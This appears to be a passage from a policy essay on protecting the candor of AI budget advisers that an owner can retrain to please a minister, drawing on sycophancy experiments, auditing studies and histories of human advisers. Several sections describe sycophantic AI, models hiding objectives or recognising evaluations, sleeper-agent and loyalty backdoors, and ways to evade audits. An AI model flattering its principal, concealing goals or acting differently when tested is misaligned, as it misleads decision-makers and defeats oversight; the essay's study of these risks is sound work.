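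The same fragility would help a new minister who wanted to restore the adviser. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to fix ten kinds of fault. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on a single chip. The best methods substantially reduced the faults, including on a test the agents had not trained against, and outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours. The paper lists sycophancy among the faults that public tests can already measure. Repair should therefore take little training if the new minister knows there is a fault and has a good test for it. The same tools might make an adviser more agreeable just as easily, though the study did not try this.

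*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained models to misbehave only when a particular cue appeared, and this behavior survived later safety training. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined methods meant to make models forget hazardous knowledge and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Retraining for agreement may likewise leave much of an adviser's forecasting ability intact. If so, restoring its candor would be easier than training a new adviser from scratch. No experiment has yet tested this on a model retrained to please one principal.

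A developer therefore can't currently hand over an adviser's weights and rely on its own training to keep the adviser candid. To protect candor, someone has to restrict what the owner does with the weights, or at least find out about it.

### What an auditor needs to see

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an experiment close to the minister's case. The researchers trained a model to give whatever answers a reward model would score highly, even when these were worse for the user, and to avoid revealing this. Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to discover it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions, and it failed.

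The fourth team's failure is only one result, and the team lacked both the weights and the data, so it doesn't show which mattered more. Later work suggests that access to the model's internals can be enough. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary English. AI auditors with the tool were better than those without it at finding faults that researchers had planted, and could succeed without the training data. This could be very useful if the ministry had deleted the minister's ratings.

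Having the original model also helps. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of retrained open-weight models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find behavior that the training had hidden. To allow this comparison, the ministry would have to hand over the adviser's retrained weights as well as its answers.

One difficulty for auditors who can only ask questions is that standard tests of ability may show nothing wrong. Four of the five models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warmer kept roughly their original scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and all five refused harmful requests about as often as before. The ministry could truthfully announce that its retrained adviser had passed the usual tests.

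The adviser's written reasoning may not help much either. In one trial by So and Imas, the model's reasoning included a calculation that a cut would secure the bonus, then a statement that the bonus should not be the main reason. Its recommendation to the chief executive left out both and cited the chemist's departure. A board that read only the recommendation wouldn't have seen the calculation, though this doesn't prove concealment, since a short recommendation omits many things. Lindsey expects written reasoning to become less informative as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

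A model may also react to being tested. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool on Claude Opus 4.6, they found signs that the model had sometimes recognised an evaluation without mentioning it. An adviser that gave candid answers only when it recognised an evaluation would pass an audit based on questions.

### Secret loyalty and open agreeableness

Much of the research on detection concerns models that secretly serve someone. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests when operators, auditors and users haven't been told. The paper argues that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties, such as those in a developer's published guidelines, but that secret ones need technical defences.

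The retrained budget adviser would be secretly loyal if the minister hid the order to retrain it, but openly loyal, with the same weights, if the ministry announced that it had trained the adviser on the minister's ratings. Nobody would need to detect the retraining if the ministry disclosed it.

Security rules may not cover the minister's order. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, want governments to keep their AI systems free of secret or unauthorised modifications, mainly to guard against foreign spies, insiders and terrorists. A minister who orders the retraining openly has authorised it, so rules against tampering would cover the order only if they also covered changes that the people in charge had approved.

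An AI adviser's constant agreement with the minister should be easier to detect than a carefully hidden loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic political bias the least worrying kind of tampering, because ordinary evaluations can find it fairly easily. They worry more about backdoors, which change a model's behavior only when a trigger appears. Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Qwen-2.5 models to favor a particular actor only under specific conditions. Auditors who could only query these models, with a realistic amount of access, couldn't distinguish them from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly never exposed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its general form.

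Unlike those auditors, an auditor of the budget adviser would have an obvious suspect, the minister, who has probably said in public what the forecasts should show. So and Imas suggest a test that needs no access to the weights. The tester keeps the task the same, varies whether the boss's interests conflict with the organisation's, and checks whether the advice changes. The auditor could submit the same tax figures twice, once as the minister's plan and once as the plan of a fictional country. A lower forecast for the fictional country would be good evidence of bias. But this test, like asking with and without the minister's opinion, would miss an adviser that had become optimistic about every budget.

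A minister who expected an audit could also make the bias harder to find by having the engineers train the adviser to agree only in conversations from the minister's own account. This would turn an ordinary bias into a backdoor. An auditor using any other account would get candid forecasts, and would probably have to examine the weights, the training data or the minister's conversations to find the bias.

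## Experiments and surveys on people who take AI advice

A slanted forecast does little harm if the minister ignores it. In theory, someone who expects flattery can discount it, and someone who dislikes it can ask for a blunter adviser. Two large studies of how people actually respond seem to contradict each other. In one, agreeable AI made people surer of themselves, and they liked it. In the other, a sycophantic AI moved people away from what they were inclined to do, and they didn't want it to be more sycophantic.

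### Being told you did nothing wrong

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 language models with human advisers and reported that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. The counts in their preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) show that this figure is in percentage points. On roughly 3,000 questions about personal matters, the human advisers endorsed the person's actions in 39% of the replies that took a clear side. The models did so in 77% to 94%, on average 48 points more and more than twice the human rate. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, the gap was 51 points. The human rate there was zero by design, because Cheng and colleagues had chosen posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. According to Stanford's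 *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, the 49 figure covers both sets.

Most replies to the personal questions took no clear side. People explicitly endorsed the user's actions in 12% of all their replies, and the models did so in 11% to 40%. The models differed more consistently from people in how rarely they objected. People explicitly disapproved in 19% of their replies, while no model did so in more than about 7%. A budget adviser could fail a minister in the same way, by neither praising a plan nor finding fault with it.

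Strangers on Reddit may be unusually blunt. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis Says, 2026) quotes a letter to *Science* in which Shaoshuai Meng objected that highly rated online comments may not capture real social life, where people also flatter each other. It also quotes the reply from Cheng and colleagues, who said that one thing people commonly want from advice is a judgment from someone with no stake in the conflict, and that it is an open question whether friends would differ from AI more or less than strangers do. For a ministry, the fair comparison would be between the AI and an official whose career depends on the minister.

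The experiments then tested how agreement affects people. In the first, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum. In one dispute, a man tells his relatives at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Some participants read a reply saying they were not in the wrong, and others read one saying they were. The second experiment used similar replies but told participants that the replies came from either a person or an AI. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues had instructed the model to treat the participants' conduct either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

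The table shows how much higher or lower people scored, on seven-point scales, after agreeable replies than after disapproving ones.

| | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Real quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Feeling of being in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

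When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreeable ones. The agreeable replies therefore also harmed someone outside the conversation.

Neither a warm tone nor being told that the reply came from an AI made a detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. But agreement had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. That is worrying for a ministry, because an official forecasting model probably looks more objective than a chatbot.

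### Advice on thirty decisions

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann gave 1,510 US adults ten tasks each from a set of 30. Some tasks had right answers, such as estimating a tax bill or forecasting a company's earnings. Others were matters of preference, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Most of the tasks paid real money that depended on the choice. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or after a few minutes with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

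Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, and 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet its advice brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, when it should have pushed them further apart if they had taken those arguments at face value. Without AI, the two groups' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely choices typically vary). The ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22, and the estimated gap was smaller in 25 of the 30 tasks.

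Narrowing isn't always an improvement, because people with different tastes have no reason to give away the same share of $3. Participants' accuracy on the tasks with right answers improved by 0.12 standard deviations, which is better evidence that the advice helped. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot simply told people useful things. The narrowing was greater in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts, and it didn't depend on how long people chatted.

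The chatbot instructed to build confidence did worse. Supporting arguments made up 77% of the points it raised, and it stated fewer facts and gave the right answer less often. It narrowed the gap by only 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The extra sycophancy therefore cancelled about 85% of the narrowing, but it didn't leave people further apart than if they had decided alone.

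Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. About 85% correctly predicted that the ordinary chatbot would be sycophantic, but 82% expected it to drive people apart, and only 10% expected a narrowing as large as the one that occurred. The survey mentioned sycophancy before the prediction questions, which may have made the experts more pessimistic. They were right that sycophancy pushes people apart, but they seem to have underestimated how much useful information the chatbot also provides.

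### Why the studies seem to clash

Much of the disagreement comes from the comparison groups. Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that approved of the user with one that disapproved. The one-point difference in the live chats could mean that approval made people surer, that disapproval made them less sure, or both. They acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. Conlon and Schwardmann compared AI advice with no advice, and a somewhat slanted adviser can easily be better than none.

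The minister already has a candid model and wants a more agreeable one, so neither of these comparisons matches the choice an owner makes in retraining an adviser. The closest match in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is between their two chatbots, and the more agreeable one gave worse advice. On this comparison, which matters most for retraining, the two studies' results point the same way. An owner could still truthfully say that a mildly sycophantic adviser is better than none, but that is a poor reason to make a candid one worse.

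The tasks also differ. None of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks asked people to judge their own past behavior toward someone they knew, though some involved moral choices, and the results for those did not differ significantly from the rest. People may find it easier to change their minds about a tax estimate than about whether they wronged a relative. Conlon and Schwardmann allow that sycophancy might do more damage where people's identities are at stake.

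Feeling more in the right is an error if the person was wrong, as the Reddit forum had judged in the imagined disputes. It may not have been an error in the live chats, because Cheng and colleagues deliberately sought out ambiguous quarrels and the disapproving model condemned people regardless of what they had done, which made it no more candid than the agreeable one.

Researchers don't agree on what counts as sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts, 94.3% of whom called sycophancy a significant problem. But individual experts' ratings of 24 specific behaviors agreed only weakly, scoring 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The experts tended to count support for a user's position as sycophantic even when the model only selected or framed evidence in its favor. They were much less inclined to count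 deference to the user as a person, unless it was explicit, as with unearned praise.

These differences can reverse a model's ranking. SycEval tests whether a model gives in when a user disputes a fact, and it ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested. Gemini ranks as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures excessive approval in personal advice. A ministry that wanted its adviser to pass an audit could therefore gain a lot by choosing the test.

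Still, both studies suggest that how an adviser speaks matters less than what it says. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, tone didn't change people's judgments. In Conlon and Schwardmann's, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did. Ye and colleagues describe similar findings by Rathje and colleagues (2025), in which validation mainly made people enjoy the chatbot more, while one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme. A rule protecting candor could therefore leave politeness unregulated and focus on which evidence reaches the minister, although training for a warmer tone can still reduce accuracy.

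### Do people want an agreeable adviser?

Cheng and colleagues' participants rated agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted their source more. In the two experiments that presented every reply as coming from an AI, participants also said they were about 13% more likely to use it again. Of the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed, 74.5% agreed that users prefer sycophantic responses.

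Conlon and Schwardmann found no demand for more sycophancy. After each chat, participants rated the chatbot on five-point scales and said whether they wanted the same one for a later task, knowing that their choice might be put into effect. The more sycophantic chatbot scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment, and the share who wanted it again was 1.5 percentage points smaller. These differences are tiny, and the last is only marginally significant, but they all go against the idea that people want ever more agreement.

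The two results are compatible if people like agreement only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that developers may already have found roughly the level users like best. They put the same opening questions to 102 other models, including some as recent as Claude Fable 5.1, and every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments. But the models had not become significantly more sycophantic since 2024.

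Ye and colleagues report that Rehani and colleagues (2026) divided the sycophancy that users perceive into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, and found that users viewed some of these more negatively than others. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI, but cautions that their preferences in actual use may differ.

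The retired teacher's right to an agreeable model doesn't depend on how many people share her taste, so these findings don't affect it. They are more of a problem for a company that defends a very sycophantic model by saying its customers want it. Even a sincere preference may rest on a mistake. Stanford reports that participants rated the agreeable and disapproving models equally objective, so some people who preferred the agreeable one may have thought its opinion was impartial.

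Disclosing that a reply came from an AI didn't protect participants, but Cheng and colleagues didn't tell them, before they answered, that the AI had instructions to agree. A notice that a ministry had trained its adviser on the minister's ratings would be much more specific, and parliament might well react to it differently.

### From volunteers to a minister

Both studies recruited members of the US public rather than office-holders, and the participants had an apology or a few dollars at stake. A minister's budget forecast resembles Conlon and Schwardmann's forecasting task because it has a right answer, but it also resembles the quarrels in Cheng and colleagues' study because the minister has publicly taken a side. It is hard to say which resemblance would matter more. Conlon and Schwardmann paid people for accuracy, whereas a minister may gain more from a favorable forecast than from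 an accurate one.

A minister would consult the same adviser for years, while Cheng and colleagues studied single interactions and Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment typically took an hour. Experience might help, since people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings after talking to the ordinary chatbot, perhaps because they had learned to discount its agreement. But long use may also make human disagreement harder to bear. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that the effect in its title develops over time, and its experiments include the neutral AI that Cheng and colleagues lacked. A minister who came to find economists tiresome would lose the people most likely to notice that the adviser had changed.

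Both teams also made their models more agreeable by instructing them, without changing any weights. Ibrahim and colleagues compared instructing models to be warm with retraining them to be warm, and found that retraining had a larger and more consistent effect on errors. These experiments may therefore understate the effect an owner could have by retraining.

Retraining on one person's ratings would also slant the advice differently. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbots supported whatever each participant was already inclined to do, so people on opposite sides heard different arguments. The ministry's adviser could give the minister's optimistic view to everyone, including officials who had expected a shortfall. Those officials might then move toward the minister, narrowing the gap between them as it narrowed in the experiment. A study of such an adviser would have to measure how far the forecasts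 were from the actual receipts, because agreement within the ministry could mean only that everyone shared the minister's mistake.

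## Statistical studies of human advisers

Experiments on volunteers can't show what years of agreeable advice do to someone in power. Records from real companies and governments give some evidence of this, because they cover high-stakes decisions and advisers with careers to protect. But the advisers were human, and because nobody assigned flattery or independence at random, it is harder to tell what caused what.

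### Flattered chief executives

In *Set up for a Fall* (2011), Park, Westphal and Stern surveyed 451 chief executives of US public companies and 3,135 of the directors and senior managers they dealt with, few of whom were the chief executives' own subordinates. These colleagues reported how often in the past year they had exaggerated the chief executive's insight into strategy (3.64 times on average) or agreed with a view they didn't fully share (3.31 times). The researchers measured overconfidence by comparing each chief executive's rating of their own judgment and leadership with the colleagues' rating. They then tracked how far each company changed its strategy over two years, for instance by shifting its spending on research or moving into new products.

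Chief executives who received more flattery tended to be more overconfident (a correlation of 0.24) and to change strategy less (−0.29). Overconfidence held back change most at companies already doing worse than their competitors, and their poor results tended to continue. At such companies, a one-standard-deviation increase in flattery was associated with a 64% relative increase in the likelihood that the chief executive would lose the job (from 10% to about 16%, for example).

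The flattered executives heard bad news about as often as the others did, so the harm seems to have come from how they reacted to it. This is a problem for the proposal to let a minister keep a flattering adviser as long as somebody else publishes a candid forecast, because the minister could read that forecast and still feel sure that the plan would work. But chief executives who sought advice from people outside their circle of friends, or with different backgrounds, changed strategy more, so other advisers may help a leader who asks for them.

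The study's main weakness is that overconfident bosses may attract flatterers. Park and colleagues checked this using 313 chief executives who had rated themselves in two consecutive years, and the results held after they controlled for earlier overconfidence. A complacent company culture could still produce both the flattery and the reluctance to change. The correlations are modest, with flattery accounting for about 8% of the variation in strategic change. The sample also leaves out chief executives who left within three years of the survey, including any whom flattery ruined quickly.

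Flattery can also damage a leader's reputation. *Too Naïve to Lead*, which reports studies with 4,612 participants, found that leaders who reward flatterers often look naive to people who see them do it. A minister who secretly trained a model to flatter would avoid this damage.

### Growth figures and night-time light

*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares the economic growth that governments reported with the growth in night-time light that satellites recorded. Light tends to increase with economic activity, and governments can't easily fake it. The data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the same title. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported higher growth than democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, reporting true growth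 of 2% as 2.7%.

Light is a rough measure of output, and autocracies might produce more output per unit of light. Martinez found that the gap remained after he allowed for many differences between countries, and that it was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced weaker constraints. In the UChicago Harris interview *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, he adds that autocracies avoid inflating figures that others can check, such as international trade. The exaggeration is concentrated in public investment and government consumption. An auditor of an AI budget adviser might therefore look hardest at the parts of the forecast that nobody outside the ministry can verify.

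These results concern what governments publish, which may differ from what advisers tell leaders in private. A ruler can announce one figure and rely on another. The former Chinese premier Li Keqiang reportedly admitted that his country's official GDP figures were unreliable, so he doesn't seem to have been misled by them. An owner who retrained the only copy of a forecasting model to produce pleasing public figures would find it harder to keep an accurate forecast for private use, because the model would no longer produce one.

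Elected governments also have something to gain from exaggerating growth. *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting* (2019) made a similar comparison with light in democracies and found that overstating growth by about 1% preceded a 0.5% increase in support for the incumbent. This suggests why a minister might want false figures, though it doesn't prove that they won the votes.

*The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) found that whenever autocracies grow more slowly than democracies, the difference is concentrated in regimes built around one person. The causes it documents are low private investment, poor public services and conflict. Yes-men might contribute to all of these by giving bad advice, but the study doesn't show that they do.

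### Optimism in official budgets

The official budget forecaster is the closest human parallel to the ministry's AI adviser. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel 2011) compared official forecasts with actual results in 33 countries, 26 of them European. On average, governments forecast better budgets and faster growth than they got.

| Forecast made | Budget balance too optimistic by | Growth rate too optimistic by |
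|---|---|---|
| One year ahead | 0.2% of GDP | 0.4 points |
| Two years ahead | 0.8% of GDP | 1.1 points |
| Three years ahead | 1.5% of GDP | 1.8 points |

Honest forecasters also make larger errors when they look further ahead, but over many years their errors should roughly cancel out. These errors did not cancel out. Three years ahead, the US and UK forecasts were too optimistic by about 3% of GDP, roughly the size of their average deficits, so both governments kept predicting that their deficits would disappear. Forecasters were also more optimistic than usual during booms, which they expected to last, and during slumps, which they expected to pass.

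The table probably overstates the bias. Many of the European three-year series run only from 2001 to 2009, so they are heavily affected by the global recession, which also surprised independent forecasters. Frankel also acknowledges that a budget can miss its forecast because politicians later overspend, even if the forecaster was honest.

Frankel also found that euro countries, which had agreed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP, made forecasts that were even more biased in booms than those of other countries. He concludes that leaders met their targets by changing their forecasts instead of their policies. A deficit limit gives a minister a reason to want an optimistic forecast, and a ministry that can retrain its forecaster can easily get one.

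Agreeable forecasts can also be pessimistic. Canada's official budget forecasts were too pessimistic on average, perhaps because caution reduced the risk of missing a balanced-budget target. An AI adviser trained to please a cautious minister might likewise exaggerate shortfalls, and a test for optimism alone would miss this.

### Chile's expert panels

Frankel's favourite exception is Chile, which depends heavily on copper exports. Its budget rule lets the government run a deficit above target only when output is below its long-run trend or the copper price is below its ten-year trend. When they are above trend, the government must save the extra revenue. A finance minister who could define the trend could call any boom permanent, so two panels of outside experts judge the trends, one for output and one for copper.

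The finance ministry, Ministerio de Hacienda, has invited more than 20 specialists to each panel. A record from its budget office, Dipres, lists 25 experts who submitted projections for trend output, but the answers are published without names, which should make it hard for a minister to punish an expert for an inconvenient projection.

Chile's official one-year-ahead forecasts were too low on average, by 0.8 percentage points for growth and 1.4% of GDP for the budget balance, and they didn't become more optimistic in booms. Frankel credits the expert panels, which he dates to 2000, though the ministry says it has consulted experts since 2002. But his averages cover 1977 to 2009, so at least 23 of the 33 years came before the panels, and Chile may already have been cautious. Its average budget error was also larger than the 0.2% of GDP average for all countries, though in a safer direction.

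More recent forecasts have been much worse. According to USS (2026), a policy centre at Chile's Universidad San Sebastián, the 2024 budget assumed revenue of 23.1% of GDP, but the government collected 21.9%. In 2025 it expected 24.5% and collected 21.4%. Growth forecasts were probably not the main problem. OCEC UDP (2025), an economic observatory at Universidad Diego Portales, found that the ministry had forecast growth more optimistically than earlier administrations, but that growth over the previous three years had been in line with its forecasts.

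The panels never controlled the revenue forecast. Chile has had an independent fiscal council since 2019, but the council analyses forecasts that the ministry and its budget office make (Consejo Fiscal Autónomo, 2026). Protecting some inputs to a forecast therefore doesn't protect the forecast. A ministry forbidden to retrain the model that predicts growth could still get a budget it likes by retraining the model that estimates tax receipts from growth.

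### Fiscal councils and the selection problem

A fiscal council is a public body that makes or reviews budget forecasts independently of the government. *Fiscal Council Dataset* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), produced for the International Monetary Fund, counted 54 councils at the end of 2024. *Independent fiscal councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2019) found that countries with councils had more accurate and less optimistic forecasts, but described the evidence as tentative.

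The councils' effect is hard to measure because governments that accept an independent adviser may already be more honest than those that refuse. Their forecasts would then look better even if the councils did nothing. Frankel's sample has a related problem, since it includes only governments open enough to publish their forecasts.

Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia (2026), in *Does oversight pay off?*, deal with much of this by using differences in when countries set up councils. They studied 55 European and Latin American countries from 1998 to 2019. They compare the change in a country's forecast errors after it creates a council with the change over the same years in countries that have not created one, so lasting differences in honesty between countries cancel out.

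Suppose the average forecast error falls from 2% of GDP to 1.2% in a country with a new council, and from 1.5% to 1.3% in a similar country without one. The council's estimated effect under this method is the difference between the two improvements, or 0.6 points. Metz and colleagues found that councils reduced errors in forecasts of growth, government revenue and government spending. Growth forecasts improved within two years, but revenue and spending forecasts took four to five years to improve.

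The method can't rule out that a government had decided on its own to improve its forecasts. If the first country had just appointed a reforming finance minister who would have cut the error by 0.5 points anyway, the council's contribution would be only 0.3. A country might also create a council after a run of unusually bad forecasts, when its errors were likely to shrink in any case. The delay in the improvements is some evidence against these explanations, since one might expect a reforming minister's forecasts to improve at once. Metz and colleagues think that governments gradually become more careful because repeated scrutiny puts their reputations at risk. The results are fairly good evidence that councils make forecasts more accurate, but weaker evidence that they reduce optimism, because errors also shrink when a council corrects poor technique.

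The same problem will arise with AI advisers. The ministries that volunteer to lock their models' weights will probably be those least tempted to change them, so their good forecasts will be weak evidence of what a lock would do elsewhere. A parliament could learn much more by imposing the lock on all ministries in random order.

### What independence can cost

The clearest disadvantage of outside advisers in these studies is a lack of information. Merola and Pérez (2013), in *Fiscal forecast errors*, examined deficit forecasts for 15 European countries from 1999 to 2007 and found that the European Commission's and the OECD's forecasts shared some of the problems of the governments' forecasts. They suggest that outside forecasters study official forecasts for the private information in them and pick up the political bias too. An earlier version of the paper found that governments' forecasts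 were no worse than the international organisations'. An unaltered AI model outside the ministry could fail in the same way if it had to rely on the ministry's summary of tax receipts.

Politicians can also manipulate the assumptions that an independent forecaster must use. Frankel describes how US politicians gave tax cuts expiry dates while openly planning to extend the cuts, which forced the Congressional Budget Office to forecast a limited loss of revenue. A minister could manipulate an AI adviser's assumptions in the same way without changing its weights.

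Cautious forecasts can be unpopular too. Chile's government insisted on saving most of its copper revenue during the boom that peaked in 2008, which helped push its poll ratings very low. A year later, when it could spend the savings in a recession, its president and finance minister were more popular than any officials in the previous two decades. A minister who faced an election during the boom might have lost office before the policy became popular.

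Governments sometimes listen to a warning too late or do too little about it. Consejo Fiscal Autónomo reports that, after concerns that Chile had overestimated its 2024 revenue, the ministry and members of congress agreed to seek international help with the estimates and to use the council's recommendations. The 2025 forecast then missed by more than twice as much as the 2024 forecast. Frankel, Metz and colleagues measured the accuracy of forecasts, so their results don't show how often governments ignore good advice or whether independence causes delays and leaks.

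### An adviser that nobody has to dismiss

*Improving fiscal performance through fiscal councils*, an OECD paper, argues that councils need autonomy, credibility and freedom to publish. Frankel suggests laws that protect panel members from dismissal, as many countries protect central bank governors. A ban on dismissal would do little to protect an AI adviser, because the minister can retrain it without dismissing it. The equivalent protection would have to restrict changes to its weights.

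An AI adviser is also easier to influence than a panel of experts. A minister who wanted to shift the median estimate of a panel of 25 experts would have to influence several people, any of whom might complain. Twenty-five copies of one model wouldn't offer the same protection, because their answers would differ only through randomness. A panel of models from different developers would be a better substitute, provided the ministry couldn't retrain them all.

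If Metz and colleagues are right about reputation, their results apply to AI advisers only when people can tell which adviser made which forecast. Since a retrained model keeps its name, a ministry could go on advertising the accuracy of the old version. To prevent this, the ministry would have to keep a separate track record for each version of the weights.

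## Case histories of protected advisers under rulers

A council that improves forecasts on average may still fail when a ruler loses patience with it. Histories of individual advisers show who noticed such failures, who objected, and whether objecting helped the adviser. They can't show how often such failures happen, because historians and reporters mostly record the dramatic cases.

### Critics on the emperor's payroll

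Chinese emperors employed officials whose duties included telling them they were wrong, a practice known in English as remonstrance. Under the Tang dynasty (618–907), a few officials held posts for criticising the emperor's decisions, while a separate body, the Censorate, investigated and impeached other officials. By the Ming dynasty (1368–1644), censors did both. Custom was the critics' main protection, since no court could overrule the emperor. Confucian teaching held that loyal ministers should speak up and good rulers should listen, and an emperor who punished his critics could expect later historians to condemn him.

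The most famous success is Wei Zheng, who served as a critic to the Tang emperor Taizong (reigned 626 to 649). Taizong took power by killing two of his brothers, including the crown prince. Wei Zheng had worked for the crown prince, but Taizong still gave him the post. According to the *Zizhi Tongjian*, a history that Sima Guang and his colleagues finished in 1084, Taizong wanted to conscript boys under eighteen if they were big enough. Wei Zheng repeatedly refused to sign the order, and the emperor eventually gave in. In another story, Taizong left court threatening to kill Wei Zheng, and the empress put on formal robes to congratulate her husband on having such an honest minister.

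Even this protection depended on the emperor's mood. Wei Zheng died in 643, and within months Taizong began to suspect him of favoring a faction. Taizong also heard that Wei Zheng had shown copies of his criticisms of the emperor to a court historian. He had tolerated criticism to his face for years, but this record of it seems to have bothered him a great deal. He had the memorial stone on Wei Zheng's grave, whose inscription he had composed himself, pulled down. Two years later, after a failed invasion of the Korean kingdom of Goguryeo, he said that Wei Zheng would have stopped him, and had the stone put back.

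The story is probably embellished. Court historians wrote the first accounts under Taizong's dynasty, and he asked to see what they had written about him. Later officials retold the story to shame their own emperors into listening.

The Great Rites Controversy of 1524 went differently. The Ming emperor Jiajing had come to the throne three years earlier, aged thirteen, because his cousin had died without a son. Senior officials insisted that for ritual purposes he treat a dead uncle, who had been emperor, as his father, and call his real father his uncle. Jiajing wanted to honor his real father as an emperor. When he was about to get his way, more than 200 officials, including censors, knelt wailing outside a palace gate and refused to leave. His guards arrested well over a hundred of them and flogged most of those, and at least sixteen died.

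Everyone at court knew what had happened, but nobody could do anything about it, because the guards and judges all answered to the emperor. Jiajing promoted the few officials who had taken his side. In 1527 he put one of them, Zhang Cong, in temporary charge of the Censorate, and Zhang purged it.

A defender of rulers could fairly say that these officials were pressing a contested view of ritual rather than protecting the truth, since some scholars agreed with the emperor. The officials had also stated their view for three years and were now trying to stop him from acting against it. An AI budget adviser that forecasts a shortfall and then helps with whatever budget the minister chooses is candid without being obstructive. But the Ming system didn't distinguish candor from obstruction, and the emperor could punish both in the same way.

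### Machiavelli's few truth-tellers

Niccolò Machiavelli addressed this problem in chapter 23 of *The Prince*, written around 1513. He warned that a prince who punishes honesty will hear only flattery, but one who lets everybody speak freely will lose their respect. His solution is for the prince to choose a few wise advisers and allow only them to tell him the truth, and only about what he asks. The prince should ask often and about everything, get angry if he finds that someone has held back, and then decide alone.

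A minister could easily keep one AI adviser candid and consult it in private, so that unwelcome forecasts would cause little embarrassment. But the condition that advisers speak only when asked is a bad one for a budget model, which could record falling receipts all year without reporting them until the minister happened to raise the subject.

Machiavelli's advisers also depend entirely on the prince who licensed them. In the economic models' terms, their licence is a promise the prince can withdraw without penalty. Machiavelli more or less accepts this, because he thinks a prince who isn't wise can't be well advised. He allows one exception, a foolish prince who leaves everything to a single very prudent adviser, but he expects that adviser to take the state before long. Machiavelli's advice therefore helps a minister who already wants to hear the truth, but does nothing for the public when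 the minister doesn't want to hear it.

### Thirty days' notice

In 1978 the US Congress tried to protect official critics by law. The Inspector General Act placed inspectors general inside federal agencies to investigate fraud, waste and other wrongdoing, and had them report to both the agency head and Congress. A president could remove one for any reason but had to tell Congress why. The Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025) places this arrangement between no limit on removal and removal only for cause, meaning a serious fault that the law specifies.

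On his first day in office in 1981, Ronald Reagan removed all 15 inspectors general then serving. Members of both parties objected, and he later renominated five of those he had removed. L. H. Fountain, who chaired the House committee responsible, thought the worst damage was the impression that inspectors general were political appointees who should expect to leave with each administration. For the next four decades, new presidents kept the inspectors general they inherited, although no law required it.

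Congress has required presidents since 2008 to give it 30 days' notice before removing an inspector general, and since 2022 to include detailed reasons specific to the case. The older wording was weak enough that at least one federal court accepted a notice saying only that the president had lost confidence in the official, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General: The First Tests of New Statutory Requirements*. Congress still cannot veto a removal under the stronger rule, but it has a month to ask questions and make the removal embarrassing.

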